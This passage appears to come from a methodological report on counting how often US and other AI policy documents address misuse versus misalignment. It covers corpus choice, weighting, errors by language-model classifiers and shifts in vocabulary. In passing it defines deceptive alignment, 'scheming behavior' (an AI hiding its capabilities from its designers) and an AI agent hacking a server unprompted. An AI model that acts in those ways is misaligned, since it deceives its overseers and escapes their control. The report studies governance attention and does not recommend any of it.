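The taxonomy doesn't settle which, because MIT has published it in both orders. In the March 2026 version of the paper by Slattery and colleagues, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, on the project's website, reverses them. Hung and colleagues number the names as the website does but the definitions as the paper does. Someone may have pasted the definitions from one version beside the names from the other, but that wouldn't show which version the language model used when it scored the documents.

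| Reading | Documents that mention cyberattacks and weapons | Ratio to 7.1 | Documents with good coverage | Ratio to 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The names are right | 112 | 2.9 to 1 | 48 | 4.8 to 1 |
| The definitions are right | 160 | 4.2 to 1 | 62 | 6.2 to 1 |

The names are the more natural choice because Hung and colleagues use them throughout the paper, but there is weak evidence for the definitions. Only 20% of the 160 documents scored on 4.2 also mention finance and insurance, which seems low for documents about fraud. And 415 of the 684 documents mention national security, so one might expect cyberattacks and weapons to come up more often than scams. But MIT's fraud subdomain includes humiliating or sexual fake images, and a bill against those would not need to mention banks.

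Misuse leads under both readings, so the error changes only the size of the gap. Anyone who quotes the ratio should give both values. Checking whether a few of the documents that scored highest on 4.2 are about scams or malware would probably show which reading is correct.

### Why the counts cannot be added

It is tempting to add 130, 160 and 112 and report that 402 documents mention misuse. But a bill that mentions propaganda, scams and malware adds one to all three counts. For two subdomains, the number of documents that mention at least one is:

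|*A* ∪ *B*| = |*A*| + |*B*| − |*A* ∩ *B*|

Here |*A*| and |*B*| are the two counts, and |*A* ∩ *B*| is the number of documents that mention both. Hung and colleagues don't report these overlaps between subdomains, but the number of documents that mention some form of misuse must be between 160, if the largest set contains all the smaller ones, and 402, if no document mentions more than one form. The ratio of these documents to those that mention 7.1 is therefore between 4.2 and 10.6 to 1, whichever subdomain is cyberattacks.

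The overlap with 7.2, dangerous capabilities, is harder to handle because it affects both sides of the comparison. Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate the same 24 risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They concede that 7.2 and the weapons subdomain overlap in practice, since an AI that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

The table shows how much depends on where a researcher puts 7.2. The ranges follow from the published counts.

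| Treatment of 7.2 | Documents that mention misuse | Documents that mention misalignment | Ratio of misuse to misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 160–402 | 38 | 4.2 to 10.6 |
| Count it as misalignment | 160–402 | 123–161 | 1.0 to 3.3 |
| Count it as misuse | 160–525 | 38 | 4.2 to 13.8 |

If 7.2 is counted as misalignment, misuse and misalignment could appear in equally many documents. This may overstate attention to misalignment, since some documents that mention 7.2 may discuss only what criminals could do with a capable model. A researcher with the score for each document could replace the ranges with exact numbers and report separately the documents that mention 7.2 but neither misuse nor 7.1.

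Overlap also means that the breadth figures aren't shares of a fixed total. A new bill that covers both scams and misaligned systems would raise both figures. Breadth in one subject can therefore rise without lowering breadth in another, so it is less likely than a share to make one subject falsely appear to crowd out the other.

### A study with the opposite ranking

The 21-document study scored each document on 29 risks, and the 609 scores averaged 0.64 out of 3. "Alignment & Control" ranked first among the eight categories, and "Security & Conflict" ranked third.

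Using average scores doesn't explain the reversal. Converting Hung and colleagues' three scores to 0, 1 and 2 gives an average across their 684 documents of 0.07 for 7.1 and either 0.23 or 0.32 for cyberattacks and weapons, so misuse still scores higher.

How the documents were selected probably explains much of the difference. The author chose them for their prominence, geographic diversity and relevance to the most advanced AI. Prominent documents tend to be general frameworks that work through a long list of risks. AGORA also contains many narrow ones, which nobody would expect to discuss misaligned systems. For example, one of the 684 is a provision for research fellowships at the National Weather Service that lists AI as a possible priority. Choosing documents for their relevance to advanced AI also favours alignment more directly, because much of the concern about misalignment relates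 to advanced systems.

Alignment scores higher than security on average with or without the voluntary company frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each scored 2.3 on both alignment and security. Without them, the average would fall from 1.04 to about 0.91 for alignment and from 0.73 to about 0.56 for security. Including them makes both risks look better governed than they are in law.

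**Category boundaries** are a bigger problem. The study attributes the high score for alignment to its overlap with things AI companies already do, including safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Under the four codes used here, a duty to carry out such tests is usually dual-cause. Meanwhile, monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to hide aims it would otherwise pursue, is one of eleven topics with near-zero coverage across all 21 documents. Alignment therefore has the highest average even though the documents contain almost no rules for one of the most distinctive forms of misalignment. The misuse side is also narrower than MIT's, because fraud and disinformation make up a large part of MIT's misuse domain but don't obviously belong under "Security & Conflict".

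Finally, the study relied on a single scorer, though the author published the supporting excerpts and reasoning so that others can check the scores. At least one result looks wrong. The author says no company policy scored 3 on any individual risk, yet two company policies averaged 2.3 in a category. Scores of 2 or less can't average 2.3, so one of the statements must be mistaken unless the category scores aren't simple averages.

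Hung and colleagues have the better evidence on attention within the US federal government because their corpus is much larger and has clear boundaries. The smaller study comes closer to showing what the best-known rules for advanced AI contain. Scoring the 21 documents on the MIT subdomains could show which difference between the studies mattered most. If misuse then ranked above alignment, the categories would be responsible, whereas document selection would be the better explanation if alignment still ranked higher.

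### Proposals, enacted laws and weights

Hung and colleagues included proposals as well as enacted laws, so they describe their result as mainly a measure of "documentary attention". According to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a summary of the MIT project's April 2026 update, 44% of the AGORA documents classed as hard law are enacted, 43% are defunct and 12% are still proposals. Those figures are for the whole archive, so the proportions in the federal corpus may differ.

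Whether to include failed bills depends on the research question. A single member of Congress can introduce a bill, so bills show what individual legislators care about, while an enacted law shows what a majority was willing to accept. Bills are also introduced sooner after events than laws are passed. Hung and colleagues found that several laws took more than a year to pass, and one took 664 days. Researchers studying trends who date laws by passage instead of introduction could therefore mistake a law introduced before an event for a response to it.

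The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), the Georgetown group that runs AGORA, has also analyzed enacted laws separately. Its *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 documents enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. ETO labels "risk-related concepts", which are characteristics of AI systems such as bias or transparency, and "harms", which are real-world consequences. Neither label depends on whether anyone intended the harm, so they can't separate misuse from misalignment.

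The most common risk concept was security, followed by reliability and then safety. The "safety" label covered a review of ways to protect against AI-enabled biological attacks, which is about misuse, but also work on military systems that must operate autonomously without GPS, which is about neither misuse nor misalignment. More than half of the documents labelled "security" dealt with cybersecurity, for example an evaluation of security products for the military's mobile devices. A researcher who counted "security" as misuse would include many provisions like that one.

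ETO's ranking agrees with that of Hung and colleagues in placing system security and reliability near the top, so neither result depends entirely on failed bills. However, both studies used the same archive, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. ETO also found that most of the 147 documents commission studies, support AI work or bring people together, and that very few place concrete requirements on AI systems. Enforceable federal duties were therefore scarce for AI risks of any kind during that period.

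Counting is also difficult because a "document" in AGORA is often one section of a much larger act. ETO's examples include three entries from the defence act for fiscal year 2021, on education grants, the deceptive online targeting of service members, and the Coast Guard's use of unmanned vessels. Most of the 147 documents come from annual defence acts like this one. If every document is weighted equally, a defence act can be counted many times while a short law devoted entirely to AI is counted once. This probably raises the count for misuse relative to misalignment, since defence legislation is more likely to cover enemy attacks than misaligned models.

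Hung and colleagues acknowledge that they give a narrow document the same weight as a major executive action. The alternative is a weighted count:

*S*ᵣ = Σ *w*ᵈ × *m*ᵈᵣ

Here *w*ᵈ is the weight of document *d*, and *m*ᵈᵣ is 1 if the document mentions risk *r* and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is over all documents. In the invented example below, misuse dominates the failed bills, but more of the enacted laws mention misalignment.

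| Documents that mention each risk (invented numbers) | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Failed bills | 60 | 10 |
| Enacted laws | 4 | 8 |
| Total with one vote each | 64 | 18 |
| Total if a failed bill counts for a tenth of a law | 10 | 9 |
| Total if only enacted laws count | 4 | 8 |

There is no correct weight for a failed bill, but a researcher can report the weight at which the ranking changes. Here, misuse leads if a failed bill counts for more than 0.08 of a law. If misuse led among both bills and laws, it would lead overall with any positive weights for the two.

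Weighting by legal force can also mislead, because a binding duty to write one report may change less than a voluntary code that every large developer follows. Researchers could instead weight by the number of organisations a rule applies to, or by whether anyone can enforce it, but these methods would often give different results. Publishing separate totals for proposals, binding laws and voluntary documents is usually clearer, with a weighted total only as a supplement.

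### Laws that apply without mentioning AI

AGORA typically leaves out general laws that affect AI but weren't written for it, so it misses more law on misuse than on misalignment. US federal law banned wire fraud, hacking and the development of biological weapons long before Congress began writing AI bills, and a criminal who uses AI is still breaking those laws. No comparable older offence covers an AI system that deceives its developer, because criminal law applies to people and organisations. Existing law still partly covers misalignment, since product liability or general safety rules may make a company pay for harm that its system causes.

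Including general law would therefore probably widen the gap in legal coverage. It would also change how to interpret a low count, because legislators might write little about AI-assisted fraud either because they don't care about it or because they think fraud law already deals with it. Hung and colleagues make a similar point about finance and health care, which get little AI-specific attention but are heavily regulated in general.

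Leaving out old statutes matters less for the crowding-out claim, because a fraud law from the 1950s can't have used up committee time in 2024. Such a law might even have reduced the pressure for new laws on misuse and left more time for other risks.

Researchers can measure existing legal protection by listing specific harmful acts and looking up three things about each: whether the law forbids it, who would be liable, and whether anyone has a duty to prevent it. For example, existing law forbids a ransomware attack by someone who used a model to write the malware, but the model's developer may have had no duty to prevent it. If a company's AI agent breaks into a server unprompted, there may be nobody to convict, because hacking offences generally require intent. This method is better than adding the whole criminal code to the corpus, because almost none of the code mentions AI and the number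 of statutes on a crime is a poor measure of how well the law covers it. Researchers should report the results separately from the document counts, since they measure legal protection and not recent attention.

### Documents from other countries

Counting across governments is much harder, as the US-China comparison shows. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. The team worked in the original languages and coded individual passages with a modified version of AGORA's categories. The corpus excludes state and provincial policies but includes 16 company documents, 13 of them Chinese.

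Siddiqui and colleagues wanted to find subjects the two countries could discuss, so they graded how closely each side's documents agreed. A "strong" overlap means most of the material showed the same understanding of a risk. Two governments could get that grade for a risk each had mentioned only once, so the grades don't measure attention.

Overlap was moderate in the most relevant category, "dangerous capabilities". This category mixes misuse with misalignment, much like MIT's 7.2, but Siddiqui and colleagues describe its parts separately. They found quite strong overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the Chinese documents mentioned biological and chemical risks less often and tended to treat them as a kind of prohibited content. They found only "some evidence" of Chinese concern about self-replication, model autonomy and evasion of human control, which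 American documents discussed much more widely. This suggests that the balance between misuse and misalignment may differ between the countries, but the size of the difference can't be measured without counts for each risk.

The comparison also shows how quickly a small corpus can go out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from nine executive-branch documents, particularly President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the government rescinded after the analysis. A 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft removed that reference. A researcher needs to record each document's version and date, and decide whether to count revoked orders and superseded drafts.

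None of these studies counts risks in national AI strategies. AGORA has some documents from outside the United States, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that they are a minority and that its results don't represent AI governance worldwide. A corpus of strategies could start with the current strategy of every government that has published one, with earlier editions kept separately to measure change. Coders should read the originals where possible, because some distinctions disappear in translation. Mandarin, for example, commonly uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security.

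Counting how many strategies mention each risk is a poor way to measure attention. Strategies are long and try to cover everything, so most might mention both misuse and misalignment, and a single sentence would count as much as a chapter. The share of paragraphs about risk that discuss each subject would be more informative. Researchers should calculate that share within each strategy before averaging across countries, or the governments that publish the longest documents will dominate the result.

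## Checking and correcting classification by language models

A language model scored each of the 684 federal documents on every risk, and its mistakes don't necessarily cancel out. If it often marks misalignment as present in documents that don't discuss it, or as absent in documents that do, the measured ratio of misuse to misalignment will be wrong however large the corpus is. Researchers can correct the ratio, but only if they know how often the model makes each kind of mistake.

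### How the MIT and Georgetown team chose its model

The team chose its model in a pilot, published in October 2025 as *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. According to CSET, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to classify more than 950 documents from AGORA. Hung and colleagues add that the six documents came from several US jurisdictions. The team judged Claude Sonnet 4.5 the best performer of the five, considering both agreement and cost-effectiveness.

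Six documents may be enough to rule out a bad model, but they are far too few to show how often the chosen model errs on a rare subject. Only 38 of the 684 federal documents mention misalignment (subdomain 7.1), so a random sample of six would have about a 70% chance of including none of them. Using six reviewers makes the human benchmark more reliable but doesn't make up for the small number of documents.

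For the April 2026 update, the team replaced its five-point scale with the three-point scale that Hung and colleagues used. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes the new scale as more reliable and reports that the team also rewrote the prompts to reduce the model's overconfidence. A shorter scale leaves fewer borderline cases, so raters will agree more often even if they understand the documents no better. This is another reason to report Krippendorff's alpha.

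The shorter scale also does little to improve the measurement of breadth, because merging the upper grades doesn't clarify the line between no mention and a brief mention. Since the scale and the prompts both changed, a difference between the pilot's scores and the update's scores isn't evidence that policy changed.

The *MIT AI Governance Map*, which uses a March 2026 snapshot of the archive, reports that the MIT AI Risk Initiative has evaluated the method for reliability but that a systematic validation study is still under way. Meanwhile, the team uses spot-checks to find and fix misclassifications. Hung and colleagues leave more extensive validation to future work, along with methods for including classification error in their estimates.

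### Known biases

The pilot's most-covered risk was "governance failure", meaning inadequate regulation and oversight, but the team later withdrew that finding. The team warned in an earlier version of its website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, that the model's understanding of the term was "not correct enough" to support the conclusion. The model had apparently misclassified documents that set up governance as documents that discuss how governance might fail.

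The scoring rules now forbid this, but the problem may persist. In the federal corpus, 267 documents still count as mentioning governance failure, more than for any other risk except security vulnerabilities. The MIT AI Risk Repository team still warns that the model tends to count documents as covering risks when they contain governance-related language, and that its scores show broad patterns, not precise measurements.

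The same tendency could affect the measure of either misalignment or misuse. A model might score a routine clause about "human oversight" as misalignment, or a general reference to "security" as concern about cyberattacks. The team's warning doesn't indicate which mistake is more common.

The team has since run a similar check on another project, which classifies reports of AI incidents using the same 24 subdomains. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers classified ten incidents separately, settled their disagreements, and compared the result with eight models' classifications. The models that fell short of human-level agreement on the subdomains missed it by about one incident in ten, a difference the team considers too small to be meaningful.

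The models did much worse at assigning risk levels under the EU AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the reviewers less than would be expected by chance. Clarifying the prompt brought the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, up to the human standard. But the team developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents it used to test them, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated. The team plans to keep a separate set of human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

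These results are encouraging for language models in general, but they provide little evidence of how well the models can identify misalignment in laws. Only two of the ten incidents came from the domain that contains misalignment. Incident reports also describe harm that has already happened, whereas a law may list a dozen duties without stating what they are meant to prevent.

### How much the choice of model matters

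In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) of Japan's AI Safety Institute tested what happens when different models compare the same documents. They built a "crosswalk", which arranges two documents under a common list of subjects, in this case 15 kinds of activity such as safety testing and international cooperation.

ChatGPT-5.2 first extracted the activities from each of ten policy documents and sorted them into the 15 categories. Five other models then compared the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda with each of the other nine documents, including President Biden's 2023 executive order and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. They summarised each pair and scored its similarity in each category from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical), all using the same extracted activities and the same prompt.

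The scores still depended substantially on which model was used. They differed especially for content authentication, which covers measures such as watermarks on AI-generated images. Scores from Nvidia's Nemotron tended to differ from those of the other four models, so using only Nemotron would have produced noticeably different results.

Three AI safety researchers also scored two of the pairs, the UK agenda with the 2023 order and the UK agenda with the 2025 plan. Each model's scores differed from each researcher's by an average of 1 to 2 points on the five-point range. This average difference varied by up to 0.7 points between models, but by only about 0.3 points between researchers.

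Semitsu and colleagues describe the experts' agreement as high, which slightly overstates it. In 8 of the 30 comparisons, the standard deviation of the three scores was above 1. The experts had also read the machine-written summaries and comparisons before scoring, which may have pushed their scores closer to each other and to the models' scores than if they had read only the original documents.

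The test was also difficult because the prompts were in Japanese and contained neither worked examples nor detailed scoring rules. But the five models all received the same extracted activities, so they could not disagree about what counted as an activity. A study of misuse and misalignment depends heavily on that decision.

The crosswalk also can't show how the documents divide their attention between misuse and misalignment, because its categories mix the two. For example, the keywords for its safety testing category include both "Threat Actor Uplift Evaluation" (testing how much a model helps attackers) and "Alignment".

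Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models or taking a majority vote. This removes errors that only one model makes, but not errors that most of them share. If four out of five models classify "risk management" as a discussion of governance failure, a majority vote will keep the mistake. Researchers need human codes to find these shared errors.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Two numbers describe how a classifier errs on a given category of risk. **Sensitivity** is how often the classifier flags documents that mention the risk. A classifier with 90% sensitivity misses one in ten of these documents. **Specificity** is how often it leaves documents unflagged when they don't mention the risk. A classifier with 97% specificity wrongly flags three in a hundred of these.

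The share of documents that a model flags therefore has two parts:

*q* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)

Here *q* is the observed share, *p* is the true share, *Se* is sensitivity and *Sp* is specificity. The first term is the documents that the model flags correctly, and the second is the false positives. Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works only if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, because otherwise the model is no better than guessing.

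Suppose, as an invented example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 for both misalignment and cyberattacks. It flagged 5.6% of the federal documents for misalignment and 16.4% for cyberattacks and weapons (if the subdomain names in Hung and colleagues' paper are right). The corrected shares are:

- misalignment: (0.056 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or about 3%
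- cyberattacks and weapons: (0.164 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or about 15%

The ratio rises from 2.9 to about 5. Converting the shares back into numbers of documents shows why. About 20 of the 684 documents would really mention misalignment, and the model would find 18 of them. It would also wrongly flag 3% of the other 664, or about 20, so more than half of the 38 flagged documents would be mistakes. For cyberattacks, the model would correctly flag about 95 documents and wrongly flag 17. The number of false positives is roughly the same for both subjects, but it almost doubles the count for misalignment because so few documents mention it, and adds only a little to the count for cyberattacks.

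Missed documents have the opposite effect. Suppose the model never flags misalignment wrongly but misses 40% of the documents that mention it, perhaps because they describe it in unfamiliar words. The true share is then 5.6% / 0.60, or about 9.3%. If the figure for cyberattacks is correct, the ratio falls to 1.8.

| Error rates (invented) | Misalignment | Cyberattacks and weapons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
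| No errors, so the published shares stand | 5.6% | 16.4% | 2.9 |
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.99 for both | 5.1% | 17.3% | 3.4 |
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.97 for both | 2.9% | 15.4% | 5.2 |
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95 for both | 0.7% | 13.4% | 20 |
| Misalignment: sensitivity 0.60, specificity 1. Cyberattacks: no errors | 9.3% | 16.4% | 1.8 |

At a specificity of 0.95, almost every document flagged for misalignment would be a false positive, and at 0.944 the corrected share is zero. When both subjects have the same error rates, sensitivity cancels out of the ratio, so small differences in specificity account for all the variation in the three middle rows.

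A six-document pilot is therefore too small to establish the model's false-positive rate. Even if none of the six documents had mentioned misalignment and the model had scored them all correctly, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. To show that specificity is at least 0.99, coders would need about 300 documents that don't mention misalignment, and the model would have to score every one correctly.

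The finding that federal documents mention misuse more often than misalignment is still fairly robust. Assuming no false positives, the model would have to miss about two-thirds of the documents on misalignment and none of those on cyberattacks for the two topics to be equally common. If the model produced false positives at the same rate for both, the real gap would be wider than the published one. The size of the gap is much less certain, so researchers should quote "2.9 to 1" only as an estimate.

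### Choosing documents to code by hand

When a subject is rare, people who code a random sample of documents to measure a model's errors waste most of their effort. A sample of 200 federal documents would contain about 11 that the model had flagged for misalignment, and perhaps only a few that it had missed.

It is better to divide the corpus into groups and sample more heavily from those likely to mention misalignment. One group can hold every document the model flagged. Another can hold unflagged documents that still seem likely to mention misalignment, such as those the model scored for dangerous capabilities (7.2) or those containing words like "deceive" or "unintended". Disagreement between models can also help to select documents for checking. Srinivasan and Veeraraghavan (2026) had four models sort 1,260 public comments sent to the US Department of Agriculture, and they propose using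 disagreements to decide which comments people should read. They argue that checking accuracy on a small validated set can't reveal when models organise the same comments in materially different ways.

Everything else goes in a last group, and coders have to read some of that too. Otherwise, the model's least expected misses would go undiscovered. In a study of 694 policies on generative AI in education, *Wording Matters* (2026), a researcher checked 320 excerpts that a set of GPT-6 Astra agents had picked out and reported an accuracy score (F1) of 97.9%. The check did not measure what the agents had missed. *Wording Matters* acknowledges that this would have required coding many complete documents by hand, which was too expensive. The agents' sensitivity is therefore unknown, and they could have missed a large share of the relevant text and still received a high score.

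Here is how the sampling might work for the federal corpus. The totals of 684 and 38 are real, and all the other numbers are invented.

| Group | Documents | Coded by hand | Found to mention misalignment | Each coded document represents | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 38 | 38 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Unflagged but likely | 146 | 73 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| All others | 500 | 100 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
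| Total | 684 | 211 | 36 | | 45 |

The coders found 36 documents on misalignment, 30 of which the model had flagged. Because the coders read only some of the unflagged documents, each document they found must be weighted by the number it represents. This gives a sensitivity of 30/45, or 67%, compared with 30/36, or 83%, without weighting. Specificity is about 98.7%, since the model wrongly flagged 8 of the estimated 639 documents that don't mention misalignment.

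With a sample like this, the Rogan-Gladen formula is no longer needed, because the table already gives a corrected total of 45. The formula is more useful for applying error rates measured on one corpus to another, but this is risky because a model that performs well on long company frameworks may do badly on one-paragraph sections of a defence act.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) generalise this approach in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, under the name **design-based supervised learning**. In its simplest form, each document gets a corrected score:

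corrected score = *m* + (*r* / *π*) × (*h* − *m*)

Here *m* is the model's label and *h* is the human's, with 1 for a mention and 0 for none. The indicator *r* is 1 if a person coded the document and 0 otherwise, and *π* is the probability that the sampling rule would select it. Documents that nobody coded keep the model's label. In the example, the estimate is the 38 flagged documents, minus 8 for the false positives, plus 5 × 2 and 1 × 5 for the misses, which again makes 45.

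The full method also uses other information about each document to predict what a human would say. Its main advantage is that the model doesn't have to be accurate, and the model's errors don't have to be random. A poor model only makes the final estimate less precise. But the researcher has to know every document's selection probability, and none can be zero. The human labels also have to be right, because the method treats them as the truth.

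Coders should work **blind**, without seeing the model's label or knowing which group a document came from, because either would suggest an answer. The researcher should shuffle the groups together and give coders the original text, not a machine-written summary. Two people should code each document separately, as in the test of the codebook, because their labels are a reliable standard for judging the model only if they agree.

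### Carrying the uncertainty into the ratio

The corrected total of 45 is uncertain, mostly because of one document. The coders read 100 of the 500 documents in the last group and found one that mentioned misalignment. At 95% confidence, the true number in that group could be anywhere from 1 to about 27, which would put the total between 41 and 67 even if the count for the middle group were exact. The ratio of the 112 documents on cyberattacks and weapons to this total would then be between 1.7 and 2.7.

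A complete estimate would also correct the 112. Coders can record misuse and misalignment in the same reading, though the researcher should add a group of documents that seem likely to mention misuse. A computer can then resample the coded documents in each group with replacement several thousand times, recalculating both totals and the ratio each time. The middle 95% of the ratios is a reasonable range to publish. Resampling whole documents keeps errors on the two subjects together when they occur in the same document. The researcher should also report the difference between the two shares, because a ratio can become very large when its denominator is close to zero.

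Researchers should measure error rates separately for each category, since a model that reliably recognises malware may be poor at recognising deception by an AI system. To support claims about trends, they should also measure error rates separately for each year, or for periods of two or three years if the sample is too small. In an invented example, 5% of documents mention misalignment every year, but the model finds only half of them in 2021 and 80% of them in 2025, when the wording is more familiar. The share it identifies therefore rises from 2.5% to 4% of documents. A researcher who applied one average error rate to both years would report a 60% increase in attention to misalignment, even though the true share stayed at 5%.

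## Allowing for changes in vocabulary

A language model can sometimes recognise an idea in unfamiliar words, but a dictionary finds only the terms on its list. This is a serious limitation because governments have no settled name for misalignment. Of four official texts from 2023 to 2026 that discuss misalignment or something close to it, three don't use the word, and neither do the passages that news outlets have quoted from the fourth.

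### The wording of four official texts

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at a summit in the UK. The declaration separates "intentional misuse" from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second phrase is almost a definition of misalignment. The declaration later shortens the pair to "misuse and issues of control", without mentioning alignment.

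The section on "Interpretability, Control, and Robustness" in the Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) proposes a programme to advance "AI control systems", led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. AI safety researchers often use "AI control" to mean keeping a system safe even if it is misaligned. The plan doesn't define the term, and it gives a different reason for the research, which is that people can't predict what advanced systems will do, making them hard to use in defence. Coders who follow the text would probably classify this passage under unreliable systems rather than misalignment.

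Two months later, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require the Department of Energy to run a testing programme for advanced AI systems. It uses the terms "loss-of-control scenario" and "scheming behavior". The second term refers to an AI system deceiving its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do.

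In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies' promise to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports the same promise. The promise also covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so the passage as a whole is dual-cause.

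The table shows how often each text uses "alignment" and "control". In each pair, the first number is for uses that refer to AI systems following human intentions or staying under human control, and the second is for all uses. The counts cover the Action Plan's three policy chapters and the parts of the accord that The Western Journal quotes.

| Text | Closest wording to misalignment | "Alignment" | "Control" or "controls" |
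|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "AI control systems" | 0 of 3 | 3 of 23 |
| Senate bill, September 2025 | "loss-of-control scenario", "scheming behavior" | 0 of 1 | 5 of 5 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | "alignment" of models | 1 of 1 | 0 of 7 |

In the Action Plan, "control" sometimes refers to AI systems, but "alignment" never refers to whether they follow human intentions. The accord does use "alignment" in that sense, but its "controls" are a company's internal checks. A researcher who relied on either word alone would misread one of these two White House texts.

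"Autonomy" and "rogue" wouldn't help, since none of the four uses either word. The Western Journal mentions AI "going rogue", but in its own opening sentence rather than in a quotation. A corpus built from news reports will include journalists' vocabulary along with the government's.

Four texts can't establish a trend, especially when their authors and purposes differ. The plan and the Senate bill use different words even though they are only two months apart, so some of what looks like change over time may be a difference between authors. Comparing the plan with the accord is somewhat fairer because both came from the same White House, but company leaders signed the accord and may have influenced its wording.

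### New words and wider meanings

Changes in vocabulary can bias a count in either direction. If officials adopt new words for an old subject, a fixed dictionary undercounts it. Even a small difference in spelling can have this effect. The Senate bill always hyphenates "loss-of-control", so a search for the exact string "loss of control" finds nothing, even though the bill defines the term at length.

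If a term's meaning widens, a dictionary that uses it to measure attention to misalignment will overcount. Loss of control, for example, doesn't always involve misalignment. A saboteur could lock a power company out of the AI system that runs its grid. An operator could delete the only credentials for stopping an agent. An agency could gradually delegate decisions to software until none of its staff knew how to take them back. In all three cases, people lose control of a system that may be working exactly as designed.

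The bill's definition is close to that of misalignment, but it is broad in another way, because any one of seven kinds of behaviour is enough to meet it. These include behaving contrary to "instruction or programming", which could cover an ordinary software bug, and operating beyond the intended scope, which could cover a bank's chatbot writing a poem at a customer's request. In most of the seven cases, people could still switch the system off. A "loss-of-control scenario" under the bill may therefore involve neither misalignment nor a loss of control as defined here.

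Suppose a researcher compares two equally large sets of documents, one from 2022 and one from 2026. Mentions of "misalignment" fall from 40 to 10, while mentions of "loss of control" rise from 5 to 40. The researcher reads all 45 mentions of "loss of control". The five from 2022 all concern misaligned systems, but five of the 40 from 2026 concern something else: two describe sabotage, one describes an operator's mistake and two describe gradual delegation.

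| Dictionary (invented numbers) | 2022 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Misalignment" only | 40 | 10 | −75% |
| "Misalignment" and "loss of control" | 45 | 50 | +11% |
| Both terms, counting only uses that concern misalignment | 45 | 45 | None |

Attention to misalignment stayed the same, and only the words officials used for it changed. But if mentions of misuse doubled over the same years, counts from the first dictionary would look like striking evidence that attention to misuse had crowded out attention to misalignment.

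### When "AI" becomes "Super Intelligence"

Vocabulary drift can also affect which documents enter the corpus. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". According to the order's text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, the change applies to reports, websites, policy documents and other non-statutory writing, and agencies don't have to change older documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* adds that "SI" covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI.

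A researcher who searches only for "artificial intelligence" will probably see executive-branch attention to every AI risk drop after that date, even if agencies write as much as before. The order doesn't bind Congress, so a comparison between agencies and legislators would also be skewed. The search should include both sets of terms from 22 September or earlier, because MeriTalk reports that Trump called for the change in a speech to the United Nations on that day. The terms may need revising again, because the order also calls for draft legislation within 60 days that would define SI, and for advice on whether statutes should stop using "artificial intelligence".

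The new name also makes "superintelligence" a less reliable search term. The word used to be a fairly good sign that a text was about losing control of very powerful systems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which members of Congress introduced less than a week before the order, still uses it in roughly that sense. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill covers AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. The White House now also uses "Super Intelligence" for America.gov, a portal where people ask questions about government services. For now, the space between the two words helps to distinguish the meanings, but only while everyone spells them consistently.

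### Coding by meaning and finding new terms

The most direct remedy is to measure the subject without a dictionary. The researcher draws a random sample of passages from each year, removes the dates, and has coders apply the four codes based on each passage's meaning. A coder can recognise Bletchley's "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as misalignment even if no dictionary includes the phrase. Removing the dates keeps coders from reading a 2026 passage more generously because they expect officials to be more worried by then.

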